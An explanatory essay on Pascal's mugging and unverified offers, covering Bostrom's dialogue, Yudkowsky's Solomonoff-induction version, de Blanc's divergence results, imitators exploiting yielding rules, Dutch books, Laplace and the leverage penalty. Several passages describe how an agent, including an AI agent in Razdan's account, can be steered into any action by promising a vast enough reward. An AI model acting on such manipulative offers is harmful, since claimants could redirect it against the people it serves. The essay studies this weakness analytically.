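# Decision rules that accept large unverified offers, and how imitators exploit them

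## Why would a reasonable decision rule pay for an unverified promise?

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. A stranger asks for a small sum now and promises an enormous reward later, but offers no proof. Most people would refuse, but an agent that multiplies chances by stakes may hand over the money, because a large enough promise can outweigh almost any doubt. The thought experiment is named after Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven makes belief in God a good bet. Every quantity in the mugging is finite, so the target cannot reject the offer on the grounds that ordinary arithmetic fails with infinity.

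In an unverified offer, a claimant asks an agent, the target, to pay a price, d, in return for a promised reward, s, in the same units. The target must decide whether to pay without being able to check the promise first. The claimant may or may not be telling the truth.

### Chances times stakes

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, usually by the agent's own preferences. Credence is an agent's confidence in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. To find the expected utility of an act, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability given that act and adds up the results.

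The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this kind of bet with the choice to leave an umbrella at home when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it behind is worth 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. Suppose the order of preference stays the same, but carrying the umbrella is now worth 4, a dry walk without it 8, and getting wet 2. Leaving it behind then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The advice depends on how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better, so a claimant who can name a payoff of any size could use it to change the advice.

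Under the prevailing theory of how to pick means to one's ends, one should choose the act with the highest expected utility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). Part of the rule's appeal is how it performs over many trials. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay on gwern.net, uses the law of large numbers to argue that an agent that takes enough favourable bets ends up with roughly the average the calculation predicts.

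### Bostrom's dialogue

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) gave the case its standard form. A mugger who has forgotten to bring a gun asks a fictional Pascal to hand over his wallet in exchange for double its contents tomorrow. Pascal refuses, and refuses again when the mugger offers ten times the contents. The mugger then asks how likely the promise is to be kept, and Pascal says perhaps one in a thousand. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents, which at that probability has an expected value of twice what is in the wallet.

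Pascal still refuses, with good reason, to hand over the 10 livres in his wallet. He put the chance of seeing 100 livres tomorrow at one in a thousand. Because he doubts that the mugger has 20,000 livres, he thinks the chance of seeing that much is far lower, low enough that the larger offer is still a bad deal.

So the mugger changes the currency. Pascal, it turns out, values happy days of life without limit, counts 2,000 of them as exactly twice as good as 1,000, and has no aversion to risk. The mugger claims to come from the Seventh Dimension and to have magical powers that can deliver any finite quantity of happiness. Pascal puts the chance of such powers at one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵). The chance that the mugger has them and will also use them to keep any promise, "however extravagantly generous", Pascal puts at one in ten quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The wallet is worth one happy day, or 1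 unit of utility. A promise of 10¹⁶ days would make the deal exactly fair. The mugger offers 10¹⁸:

10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100

Pascal's expected gain from giving up a wallet worth 1 unit is 100 units. He admits that he sees no flaw in the mathematics, so he hands over the wallet.

Pascal could refuse an offer of 20,000 livres because he doubted that the mugger had the money. This kind of doubt no longer protects him once the mugger claims magic, because a magician who can produce one extra lifetime can presumably produce a trillion. The law of large numbers doesn't help much either, because at these odds Pascal would have to give up about ten quadrillion wallets for each reward he received.

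### How a short sentence outruns its own improbability

The problem got its name two years earlier from *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007), a blog post by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the post, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers "from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. Yudkowsky was concerned about an AI that reasons by some workable version of Solomonoff induction, a formal kind of Occam's razor. It bases the probability of a hypothesis on the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and each extra bit of program halves the probability. The program's running time and memory use don't affect the probability.

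The arrows are a notation for very fast growth. 3↑3 is 27. 3↑↑3 is 3 raised to the power 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents made of 7,625,597,484,987 threes. If each further arrow adds eight bits to the program, about one typed character, then going from two arrows to three divides the probability by 256. The number, meanwhile, grows from under eight trillion to one with too many digits to write out even with all the atoms in the known universe. The magic powers are improbable too, but they lower the probability by the same factor whatever number follows. Yudkowsky illustrates such a small probability with a decimal point, then as many zeros as the Bible is long, then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that fraction still gives, for practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3.

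The mathematician Peter de Blanc proved that expected utility can fail to converge when utility is computable and unbounded. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc 2007) considers an agent that gives some positive probability to every computable hypothesis consistent with its evidence. The probabilities may shrink along the list of hypotheses, but no faster than some computable function. The largest output found so far along a list of programs exceeds every computable function infinitely often, so it also outpaces the shrinking probabilities. With computable, unbounded utility, infinitely many hypotheses therefore each contribute at least 1, in absolute size, to the sum that defines expected utility, and the sum does not converge. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc 2009) extends the result to whole policies, showing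 that such an agent cannot use expected utility to choose between them if its utility depends only on what it perceives.

This is in one way worse than the mugging, because for de Blanc's agent the expected utilities of paying and refusing are both undefined. Either choice carries remote possibilities of vast value. Bostrom's Pascal gets a definite answer only by comparing one promise with one price and ignoring everything else.

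Yudkowsky would not have paid the stranger, but he could not name a principle that justified refusing. A person would laugh the stranger off, but a program built only to follow the calculation has no other basis for refusing. One of Yudkowsky's guesses was that people have an instinct to resist exploitation by arguments "anyone could make". The guess is relevant beyond a single encounter because paying for an easily made promise gives other people a reason to repeat it.

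### The yielding rule

A yielding rule pays whenever credence times promised reward exceeds the price:

pay if p(s) × s > d

Here p(s) is the target's credence, after hearing the offer, that paying will bring the reward s. Strictly, it is how much paying raises the probability of the reward, because a reward that would come anyway is no reason to pay. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, uses the same rule with the wallet's value set at 1, so the target accepts if p × u is greater than 1.

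A claimant can be sure of finding a large enough number to promise only if the target's utility is unbounded. If no outcome could be worth more than a million happy days, a target who thought the promise had less than a one-in-a-million chance of being true would keep a wallet worth one happy day, whatever the claimant said. However, capping utility has its own drawbacks.

The credence also has to stay above zero and fall more slowly than the reward rises. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* distinguishes the possible rates, and Pascal's figures show why they matter. If p stays at 10⁻¹⁶ for every promise, any offer above 10¹⁶ days succeeds. If p falls with the square root of the reward, as 10⁻¹⁶/√s, the claimant needs to offer more than 10³² days, which is just as easy to promise. If p falls as fast as the reward rises, as 10⁻¹⁶/s, the product is 10⁻¹⁶ for every s and no promise is worth the wallet.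 If p falls faster still, bigger promises are worse offers than smaller ones. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a 2010 post on the forum LessWrong, gave the general condition that an agent is vulnerable if changing one number in its evidence can push probability times utility past any limit.

Finally, the target must have no way to check the promise before paying, because a good check would move their credence in it close to 0 or 1. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) illustrates this by comparing the mugging with the St. Petersburg game, in which a player's prize doubles with every head before the first tail and the expected winnings are infinite. The people who run that game at least have to produce a coin, and in Hiller and Hasan's version they show Pascal stacks of cash, while the mugger produces nothing.

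### Promises, threats and warnings

Bostrom's claimant promises a benefit, while Yudkowsky's threatens a harm. The same multiplication applies to the threat if s stands for the size of the loss that payment would avert, but the 2010 LessWrong post treats the two as different problems. According to the post, a target can deal with the threat by resolving in advance to ignore blackmail and accept only trades that benefit both sides. This policy doesn't rule out paying for the promise, because if the promise is true, it offers such a trade.

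A resolution never to give in to threats deters only claimants who know of it and care whether they get paid, and a sufficiently strange claimant might do neither. The distinction between threats and promises is still sound, though. Someone who threatens in order to collect has no reason to threaten a target who never pays, whereas a target who turns down every promise also turns down the honest ones.

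Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) presents a further form that fits neither description. A stranger in a pub warns that a secret organisation is about to release a plague, and that the price of one pint would keep the only vaccine plant running. The stranger controls neither the plague nor the rescue. Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion and the story about the pint one in a million, for a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁵. With ten quadrillion (10¹⁶) future lives at stake, buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation. Allowing for a 99% chance that humanity dies out later anyway reduces this to a tenth of a life, and Pascal still buys the drink. The large number comes from published estimates of how long the Earth will stay habitable, so the target cannot dismiss it as something the stranger made up.

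### Baumann's reply

*Counting On Numbers* (Baumann 2009), a reply printed directly after Bostrom's dialogue in *Analysis*, compares Pascal's position to having agreed to a silly game. Two players each name a number, the higher number wins, and you go first. Few people would play. In the next version, you name n, I name m, and I win if m × 1/n is greater than 1. Baumann points out that this is the same game, since I win whenever m is greater than n. Pascal plays it when he announces a credence of one in ten quadrillion and then lets the mugger choose the reward.

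The remedy is to hear the reward before stating any probability, and to let the probability depend on it. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* quotes Baumann, who thinks it "extremely implausible" that the two should be independent. In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal applies this reasoning when he is offered 20,000 livres, but not once the conversation turns to magic.

The reply convincingly explains how this particular mugger wins, but it does not protect the target in general, because a mugger does not need to speak second. Neither Yudkowsky's stranger nor the shifty man in Kaczmarek's *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* asks for a credence. The shifty man promises at the outset to save a quadrillion lives in another dimension in return for some pocket change. A target who hears that figure first and then settles on a credence of one in a trillion still expects to save a thousand lives by paying. Hearing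 the credence first lets the claimant work out how much to promise, but a claimant who knows the arrow notation can simply promise far more than needed.

The answer then depends on how fast the target's credence falls as the promised amount grows, and the LessWrong post objects that it may not fall at all. The mugger would use the same magic to deliver ten days or 10¹⁸, so the target's credence should depend mostly on how plausible the magic is and little on the amount. A commenter replied with the example of a mugger who claims the power to keep any promise, then promises only an easy card trick. The chance of success is now perhaps 0.8, so the target can't take an estimate made before hearing the promise and apply it to whatever the mugger then promises.

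Both sides have a point, but the word "any" obscures how they differ. If 10⁻¹⁶ is Pascal's credence that the mugger would keep every possible promise, then before the mugger names a number, Pascal's credence in each promise must be at least 10⁻¹⁶. Hearing the number gives Pascal new evidence, which can lower his credence below that level. Hiller and Hasan's mugger concedes this, but the concession doesn't determine how far the credence should drop.

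Hiller and Hasan test the reply by letting their Pascal follow it. Pascal declines to give odds in advance, so the mugger asks for a formula that gives the chance of receiving x days for any x. Pascal offers 1/(10⁶ × (x + 1,000)). Under this formula no promise, however large, is worth even a millionth of a day, so Pascal can refuse a lone mugger. The mugger then produces a Boss, who guarantees that for every offer of x days, 2ˣ other people are silently promising the same. Pascal had guessed that the chance of an x-day offer was 1/2ˣ, which cancels the 2ˣ promises. Each possible x then adds nearly the same small amount once x is large, and the total grows without limit. It remains unlimited even if Pascal divides it by 10¹⁸ because the story is crazy. Pascal can restore a tiny total with a formula that falls exponentially, but the mugger asks what reason Pascal has to pick that formula, other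 than wanting to keep the wallet.

The Boss is contrived, but the question is fair. If Pascal's credence has a minimum, a large enough promise will persuade him to pay, and if it falls only in proportion to the reward, the Boss can still exploit him. A formula that Pascal makes steeper after each new offer is ad hoc. The mugger thinks refusing to give any formula is no better, and asks what else Pascal would then refuse to assign probabilities to. When pressed, Pascal admits that he has no clear idea what the formula should look like, except that it must keep the sum from diverging.

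## How does one payment invite others to copy the offer?

The first claimant to collect from a target with a yielding rule may be sincere. But once the target has paid, everyone who hears about it knows what offer the target will pay for. Some of them will be imitators, who copy the offer to get the money but cannot or will not deliver what they promise.

### From one payment to a queue

Imitators need to know how the target decides. In Russell's dialogue, Pascal's friend Arnauld warns of a gang of muggers who prey on people with unbounded utility. They just ask Pascal what he values and how likely he thinks they are to be honest, and he tells them. A target that hides its credences is only slightly safer, because each payment shows onlookers a promise that was large enough to work.

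An imitator can repeat the offer with almost no effort and, unlike an honest claimant, doesn't need to have the reward. The mugger in Hiller and Hasan's dialogue suggests a standing offer, under which Pascal could wire 1,000 livres at any moment and hope for a fantastic number of happy days. Razdan, in *Bounding the Long Tail*, a preprint on the design of AI agents, calls the exploit "cheap, scalable" and notes that the exploiter never has to deliver.

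To collect a price d from a target with credence p, each claimant must then promise more than d/p. Russell's Pascal expects his credence to vary with how each mugger looks, perhaps 10⁻¹² for one and 10⁻²⁰ for another. If those credences stay the same however much the muggers promise, the first can win a wallet worth one happy day by promising slightly more than a trillion days. The second looks less trustworthy, but only needs to raise the promise to slightly more than 100 quintillion days to win the wallet too.

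A target that counts broken promises will trust later claimants less, but they may still be able to exploit it. Suppose it halves its credence after each failure. After 200 failures, its credence is lower by a factor of 2²⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, and the next claimant can offset this by adding about sixty digits to the promised reward. Dilution, the fall in each offer's credibility as imitators multiply, also fails to protect the target if claimants can raise their promises faster than its credence falls. A claimant can also date the reward a thousand years ahead, so the target never sees the promise broken.

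Claimants choose their story as well as the size of the offer. A commenter in a LessWrong thread on tactics against the mugging observed that people assign probabilities imperfectly, so some hypotheses will seem likelier than they should. A clever and selfish person can make a living by exploiting one of these, drawing money away from legitimate problems. The thread contrasts this with an asteroid that has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the Earth, where spending money on better measurements makes sense. Nobody chose the asteroid to influence spending, whereas a target who gives in hears mostly from people who chose their stories for that purpose.

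The claimant also sets the price. A commenter under Yudkowsky's 2007 post asked why someone with such powers would not exaggerate them a little and demand six or ten dollars instead of five. If the decision rule accepts such offers, the claimant has no reason to stop at ten. A promise large enough to justify paying $5 a billion times over also justifies paying $1,000, so the first claimant who understands the rule can take everything the payer has at once.

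A mugger can also demand actions instead of money. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes a hypothetical mugger who asks the agent to spread a new cult, to spend a lifetime searching the Bible statistically for messages from God, or to help bomb some buildings. Razdan points out that the same multiplication works on any action the target would rather avoid. If the target rates an action at minus one million and gives the promise a credence of 10⁻¹⁶, any promised reward above 10²² will persuade it to act. A claimant can use this method to reverse any preference the target has.

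Asking for small payments can work against a more cautious target, whose credence falls faster than the promised reward rises. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes a mugger who asks for a penny and mentions that 1,999 more such requests will follow. Say the target's credence in a promise of s dollars, for s of at least 1, is 0.1/s². The target refuses to pay $20 for a promise of $2,000, because the expected reward is only $0.00005. But it will pay a penny for a promise of $1, which has an expected reward of ten cents, and 2,000 such payments come to $20. Broken promises eventually protect this target, because the claimant cannot make up for lost credence by promising more.

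### A target with 1,000 to spend

Suppose a target has 1,000 and pays 5 for every offer, so it can pay 200 times. Ten thousand claimants line up in random order. One of them is truthful, and the target cannot tell which. The chance that the truthful claimant is among the first 200 is

200 / 10,000 = 2%

In the other 98% of cases the target runs out of money first, having given all of it to imitators.

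The 2% figure depends on the imitators copying the price along with the words. If everyone in the queue asks for the full 1,000, only the first in line collects, and the chance that the first is the truthful one falls to 0.01%.

The number of claimants before the news spread also matters. If there were 100, one of them truthful, the target could have paid them all for a total of 500 and been certain of reaching the right one. The other 9,900 came because they heard that the target pays. They can copy the truthful claimant's words but not the ability to deliver, so there is still only one truthful claimant.

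A commenter on the 2007 post was answering someone who argued that even a tiny doubt that the mugger was lying left an unimaginably large threat. The commenter replied that taking such threats seriously means "anyone can yank my chain" with a few unfounded assertions about big enough numbers, and that once word gets around, "the world will no longer contain acceptable outcomes".

So far the objection is about losing a lot of money, and a target that believes 3↑↑↑↑3 lives may depend on its answer will think the money unimportant. Another comment on the post makes the argument harder to dismiss. The commenter agreed that a policy of heeding muggings would encourage more of them, but doubted that the manipulation alone justified ignoring the muggers. Ignoring them might be justified because the false threats would interfere with the target's response to a real one. The target would then have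 to weigh the lives at stake in this offer against those at stake in a later offer that it could no longer afford to answer.

### Saving the money for a real claimant

In a 2010 exchange on LessWrong, one participant supposed that a mugger with a genuine threat might turn up at some point in a lifetime, along with many more false ones. A person who had given everything to the first mugger would have nothing left to pay the genuine one.

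As an illustration, one participant threatened to destroy the sun unless another gave $100 to a particular charity. The second participant refused, but said that seeing the moon blown up first would be a good reason to pay. The first participant's point was that if one stranger is likely enough to be able to destroy the sun for the threat to matter, the next stranger probably is too. A claimant therefore has to convince the target that the threat is credible and that no equally credible rivals exist. Ordinary muggers do this by showing a weapon, which makes them more credible than people who only talk.

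The participant also tried to write the comparison down. Let t be the probability that the present threat is real, L the probability that a real one comes later, and i the probability that the target would recognise the later one as real. Assume the target can afford to pay only once. If it pays now, the sun survives unless a real threat follows:

1 − L

If it refuses now, the sun survives when the present threat is fake and the later one either never comes or is one the target recognises and pays:

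(1 − t) × (1 − L + L × i)

When t and L are small, refusing is better if L × i is greater than t, to a close approximation. For example, suppose the present threat has a one-in-a-million chance of being real (t), a real threat has a one-in-a-thousand chance of coming later (L), and the target would recognise it half the time (i). Then L × i is 0.0005, which is 500 times t, so the target should keep its money.

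This condition does not depend on the size of the threat, because the same sun is at stake both times. This result is attractive, but a claimant can undo it by threatening something a billion times worse than any later claimant is likely to threaten. The present threat then counts for a billion times as much as a later one, so the target pays again.

The result also depends heavily on i, the chance that the target can recognise the real claimant. If i is zero, saving the money achieves nothing. This is the case in the queue of 10,000, where all the claimants look alike. A target that pays the first 200 has a 2% chance of reaching the truthful one, while a target that keeps its 1,000 has no chance. The participant advised investigating before paying, which is sensible where possible, but by definition an unverified offer can't be investigated in this way.

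A commenter on the 2007 post had already objected, more bluntly, that a person who keeps five dollars back in case another mugger comes along is still arranging their life around muggings. The objection is a good one, because the argument for saving gives the target a reason to turn down this claimant but no reason to spend the money on lunch.

The other participant in the 2010 exchange thought that repeated muggings were a distraction. This participant argued that designers should not turn on a supposedly friendly and godlike AI if they know it will do badly in a single mugging, however well it handles other versions. The participant added that the single case is simpler, and cited the mathematician George Pólya's advice to look for a simpler problem when one cannot solve the original. The first participant answered that real situations are more likely to resemble the repeated case, and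 that constant attention to the single one would lead people into bad decisions. The first participant was also not convinced that paying in the single case was a mistake.

The second participant has the better argument about safety. A target that sets no limit on the price can lose everything to the first claimant and never get a second round in which to do better. The prospect of repeated offers therefore helps only a target that considers rival claimants before any have appeared.

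Hiller and Hasan introduce a different kind of rival. In their dialogue, a stranger asks the mugger to imagine that Pascal declines, and that the next person in the alley gives Pascal the same 1,000 quadrillion happy days precisely because he declined. Pascal thinks this is no less likely than the mugger keeping his word, so the two possibilities cancel and he keeps his wallet. Unlike the rivals in the 2010 exchange, who want the wallet's contents, this person rewards Pascal for keeping them. A queue of imitators includes no one like this, since everyone in it wants payment. The cancellation therefore depends on Pascal's judgement that the mugger's promise doesn't make the reward any more likely. The mugger objects to this judgement, pointing out that he is standing there and has given his word.

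### Is the target Dutch-booked?

The mugging is neither a Dutch book nor a money pump in the strict sense, though writers often call it a Dutch book. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, for instance, calls the deal "a money pump or a Dutch Book" because the mugger can repeat the offer until the agent is broke.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* defines a Dutch book as a set of bets that guarantees a net loss to one side. In a simple case from the encyclopedia's supplement on Dutch books, someone has a credence of 0.51 that a statement is true and also 0.51 that it is false. They will therefore pay 51 cents for each of two bets, one that returns $1 if the statement is true and one that returns $1 if it is false. Exactly one of the bets pays out, so they spend $1.02 to get $1 back.

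A mugging has an outcome in which the victim wins. If Bostrom's mugger keeps his promise, Pascal gives up one happy day and receives 10¹⁸. The target with 1,000 to spend loses all of it in 98% of cases, but in the other 2% it receives the reward. If the promised reward is 1,000,000, its expected gain is

0.02 × 1,000,000 − 1,000 = 19,000

A theorem also refutes the charge against Pascal. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved independently in 1955 that if an agent's betting odds obey the axioms of probability, no finite set of bets at those odds guarantees a loss. Believing in a tiny chance of a vast reward doesn't break the axioms. Pascal gives the promise a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ and assigns the rest to its failure, so the two add up to 1, as the axioms require.

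Even if the loss is certain because the mugger is obviously lying, that certainty comes from a fact about the mugger, not from the structure of the bets. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, specifies that the cunning bettor who makes a Dutch book knows the agent's odds but has no information about the world that the agent lacks. An imitator does have extra information, because he knows that no reward is coming. A bettor with perfectly consistent beliefs would lose in the same way to someone who had fixed the race.

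Armendt holds that the loss in a Dutch book only illustrates the real fault, which is that the agent has put two different values on the same thing. The bettor sells it to the agent at the higher price, buys it back at the lower one and keeps the difference. A money pump similarly exploits an agent who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The agent will pay a little for each swap, and after three swaps will hold what it started with and have less money. Pascal, by contrast, puts a single value on each promise. After 200 muggings he holds 200 promises, each of which he values at more than he paid.

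A genuine Dutch book does threaten agents with unbounded utility, but it takes a different form. Yudkowsky's *Trust in Bayes* restates an argument by the philosopher Vann McGee that such an agent will accept a sequence of bets that together guarantee a loss. A coin shows how this can happen. Someone tosses it until the first tail and offers the agent these bets, with the amounts in units of utility:

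| Bet | Agent loses | Agent wins | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if the first tail is on toss 1 | 3 if it is on toss 2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 4 if the first tail is on toss 2 | 9 if it is on toss 3 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 10 if the first tail is on toss 3 | 21 if it is on toss 4 | 1/16 |

The list continues in the same way, with each win one more than twice the loss in the same bet, and each new loss one more than the win before it. Every bet is favourable, so the agent takes them all. If the first tail comes on toss 1, the agent loses 1. If it comes on toss 2, the agent wins 3 and loses 4. If it comes on toss 3, the agent wins 9 and loses 10. Whichever toss gives the first tail, the agent ends up 1 unit worse off.

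The trap works only with infinitely many bets. An agent who stops after the third bet is 21 units ahead if the first tail comes on toss 4. The prizes must also grow without limit, so bounded utility blocks the trap. Some decision theorists deny that accepting infinitely many bets shows that a person is irrational. A mugger could not offer infinitely many bets anyway, and needs only a single bet to exploit someone.

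### More muggers as good news

When Arnauld warns that the gang will take his wallet again tomorrow, Russell's Pascal replies, "But that's good news!", because each further mugger offers him more expected utility than the wallet is worth. Arnauld asks whether he would still agree if he planned ahead. Pascal considers each way tomorrow's mugger might appear to him, finds that accepting has the higher expected utility in every case, and resolves to accept. His values will be the same tomorrow, and his plan today matches what he will want to do then. His only reason to change the plan is that he might misjudge the probabilities.

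Monton (2019) argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that nobody should maximise expected utility, because in some situations people who do so will needlessly end up, with high probability, "poor and on death's door". Pascal can accept this prediction and still reject the conclusion, because his calculation already included near-certain ruin, and the small chance of an enormous reward outweighed it. To persuade him, a critic would have to show that this is the wrong way to weigh outcomes. Monton proposes treating very small probabilities as zero.

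But Pascal is too quick to welcome every new mugger. More muggers are good news only if each brings a new chance of a reward and he can afford to pay them all. The target with 1,000 can calculate this for itself. When there were 100 claimants, it could pay them all, including the truthful one, for at most 500. With a promised reward of 1,000,000, its expected gain was at least 999,500. With 10,000 claimants, it can't pay them all, and its expected gain is 19,000. The 9,900 imitators have reduced its expected gain by more than 98%.

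The target invites imitators by paying where others can see. The expected utility of an act should include all its possible consequences, but the simplest yielding rule includes only the price and the promised reward. A target that pays the first claimant without considering who will hear about it has therefore made a mistake by its own standards.

A target can also underestimate what it gives up by paying. A comment under the 2007 post describes a man with $20 who meets two muggers at once, each wanting $10. One has a homemade single-shot pistol. The other is unarmed but claims that a friend with a sniper rifle is watching. If the man pays both, he can't afford the bus and has to walk home through a bad part of town, where a third mugger may be waiting. The second $10 would have paid for a safe journey home, so a target that values it at only $10 will pay too readily.

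The target may still pay after correcting these mistakes. An expected gain of 19,000 is still a gain, so the target might reasonably keep paying but do so in secret. Predicting how claimants would respond requires game theory. If utility has no ceiling, a claimant can also promise enough to outweigh the bus fare, the lost savings and the imitators together.

A target that has taken all of this into account and still pays is no longer making a mistake by its own standards, but an observer may still object. An observer who knows that everyone in the queue is lying could change the target's mind by telling it so. Monton's objection does not depend on knowing anything about the claimants, and would apply even if the target's probabilities were exactly right.

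## What does the size of an offer reveal when anyone can name any number?

A target cannot tell which claimants are lying. It knows only what each one asks for and promises in return, and any claimant can freely promise more. Whether a larger promise should make the target more or less confident that a claimant is honest depends on whether honest claimants or liars are more likely to make large promises.

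### Bayes' rule for an offer

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a credence when new evidence arrives. Here the evidence is that a claimant has named a reward of size s. Let T(s) be the rate at which the target expects to meet truthful claimants who name s, meaning people who can deliver it and will do so if paid. Let I(s) be the rate at which it expects to meet imitators who name s. The target's credence is the truthful share of everyone who names that amount:

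p(s) = T(s) / (T(s) + I(s))

Suppose the target expects 3 truthful claimants and 27 imitators a year to promise 100. Its credence in such a promise is 3/30, or 10%. If it expects 1 truthful claimant and 999 imitators to promise 10,000, its credence in the larger promise is 0.1%. The expected reward is 10 in both cases, so the claimant gains nothing by promising the larger amount.

Bostrom's Pascal reasons roughly this way while the mugger is still offering money. Few people in a dark alley have 20,000 livres, but anyone can claim to, so T(s) drops sharply between 100 livres and 20,000 while I(s) need not. Once the mugger claims magic, T(s) may stop dropping. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* raises this objection on the grounds that the same magic would produce any amount.

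Sometimes the size of an offer reveals only what the target has already said. The muggers in Russell's dialogue base each promise on the credence Pascal has just given them. A shadier mugger therefore promises more only because Pascal trusts him less, and the larger number carries no information about what he can deliver. If truthful claimants also fit their promises to the target's doubts, T(s) and I(s) move together and the number is uninformative. If only imitators do, an offer that lands just above the target's threshold is a reason for suspicion.

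The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), worked through a similar case. Someone draws one number from an urn of 1,000, and a witness who lies one time in ten announces that it was 79. If liars pick a false number at random, the two rates are

truthful: 1/1,000 × 9/10 = 9/10,000

lying: 999/1,000 × 1/999 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

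The credence that 79 was drawn is 9/10, the witness's usual reliability. The one-in-a-thousand chance of drawing 79 doesn't lower it, because a liar was equally unlikely to name that number. If the witness stands to make money from 79, and so would name it in one of every nine lies, the probability of a false report of 79 rises to 111/10,000 and the credence falls to 9/120, or 7.5%. Imitators have the same kind of interest in making large promises.

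### The limit of dilution

The target refuses when p(s) × s is no greater than the price, d. Putting the formula for p(s) into that condition and rearranging gives the number of imitators it takes to discredit a promise:

I(s) / T(s) ≥ s/d − 1

An offer to double the target's money stops being worth paying for once imitators are as common as truthful claimants. For a large promise s at price d, the number of imitators per truthful claimant needed to discredit it is almost exactly s/d, so it grows roughly in proportion to s. At a price of 5, a promise of 1,000 stops being worth paying for at 199 imitators per truthful claimant, and a promise of 1,000,000 at 199,999. If only one claimant in a queue of 10,000 is truthful, no promise up to 50,000 is worth paying for at that price. A promise of 1,000,000 is well above that limit, which is why it still looked profitable to the target with 1,000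 to spend.

Imitators can therefore discredit ordinary offers, but not astronomical ones. Bostrom's mugger asks for a wallet worth 1 and promises 10¹⁸ in return, so discrediting the promise takes about 10¹⁸ imitators for each truthful claimant. If all eight billion people on Earth made the offer once a second, they would need about four years to make it that many times. The mugger could add another zero to the promise in less than a second, and discrediting it would then take ten times as many imitators.

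The general condition follows from the same inequality. Let N be the largest number of offers, true and false together, that the target could expect to hear at any one size. A target that refuses every offer must then believe that

T(s) ≤ d × N / s

More imitators raise N, which gives the target more room, but the truthful rate must still fall at least as fast as 1/s as the size of the offer, s, grows. If the target thinks that a fixed share of claimants, however tiny, are magicians who would keep any promise and are as ready as imitators to name large numbers, some promise will always be large enough for the target to accept.

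Imitators also tend to choose numbers that are easy to say. Fewer of them name an unusual figure such as 1,000,000,000,000,007, so by the formula it deserves a little more credence than a round quadrillion. That advantage starts to disappear once an imitator learns that the figure worked and copies it.

Laplace thought that calculations like these disposed of Pascal's original wager. He compared the people who promise an infinity of happy lives in God's name with a witness who announces that the highest number has come out of an urn of n numbers, and who gains by saying so. Suppose the witness lies with probability q, and a liar names the highest number half the time. The credence is then

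(1 − q) / (1 − q + (n − 1) × q/2)

The probability that the promise is true falls roughly as 1/n. Multiplied by the n happy lives promised, it approaches 2(1 − q)/q, where q is the probability that the witness lies. For a witness who lies one time in ten, the limit is 18 lives. Laplace concluded that the infinity disappears from the product, which defeats Pascal's argument.

The credence falls as 1/n because Laplace's urn holds each number once, so any particular draw is rarer from a bigger urn. The liars contribute little to this fall, since they name the highest number half the time however large the urn is. Laplace's assumption doesn't apply if one magician could hand out any number of happy days. Someone who believes that needs another reason to think that truthful offers become rarer as they grow.

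### Hanson's leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested such a reason in 2007. Yudkowsky set it out in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) and called it a leverage penalty. If X people exist and one of them controls what happens to all the rest, a person chosen at random has a 1/X chance of being the one in control. Yudkowsky allows up to ten people to share responsibility for an event and up to ten decisions to settle any one person's fate, which raises the chance to at most 100/X.

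A target who hears that five dollars will save X lives should therefore start with a credence of at most 100/X that it holds such a position. The expected number of lives saved is then at most 100, before allowing for the improbability of the magic. If the magic has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, the offer's expected value is at most 10⁻¹³ lives, whatever number the mugger names. This limit on credence provides the factor of 1/s that imitators cannot, and its justification doesn't depend on the wish to keep five dollars.

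The count fits Bostrom's mugger less well, because he promises all the happy days to one person, Pascal. Yudkowsky notes that the argument also works for events in a network of causes without people. Perhaps one could extend it to days, since on only one day in a life of 10¹⁸ days does Pascal decide whether to have the others. But it is much less clear that Pascal should treat today as a random draw from days he may never have.

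Yudkowsky's main worry is that an agent with this penalty could never find out that it was wrong. In his story, a mugger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars. (A googol is 1 followed by 100 zeros, and a googolplex is 1 followed by a googol zeros.) The target declines, putting the probability that the offer is real at about one in a googolplex. The mugger's clothes then turn into black robes with galaxies in them, the sky tears open, and people in the next street start screaming. The target still declines, and the arithmetic supports this. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds, so overcoming odds of a googolplex to one takes on the order of a googol bits, and the eyes deliver only about a million a second. The chance that the target's neurons have spontaneously rearranged to fake the scene is also far higher than one in a googolplex.

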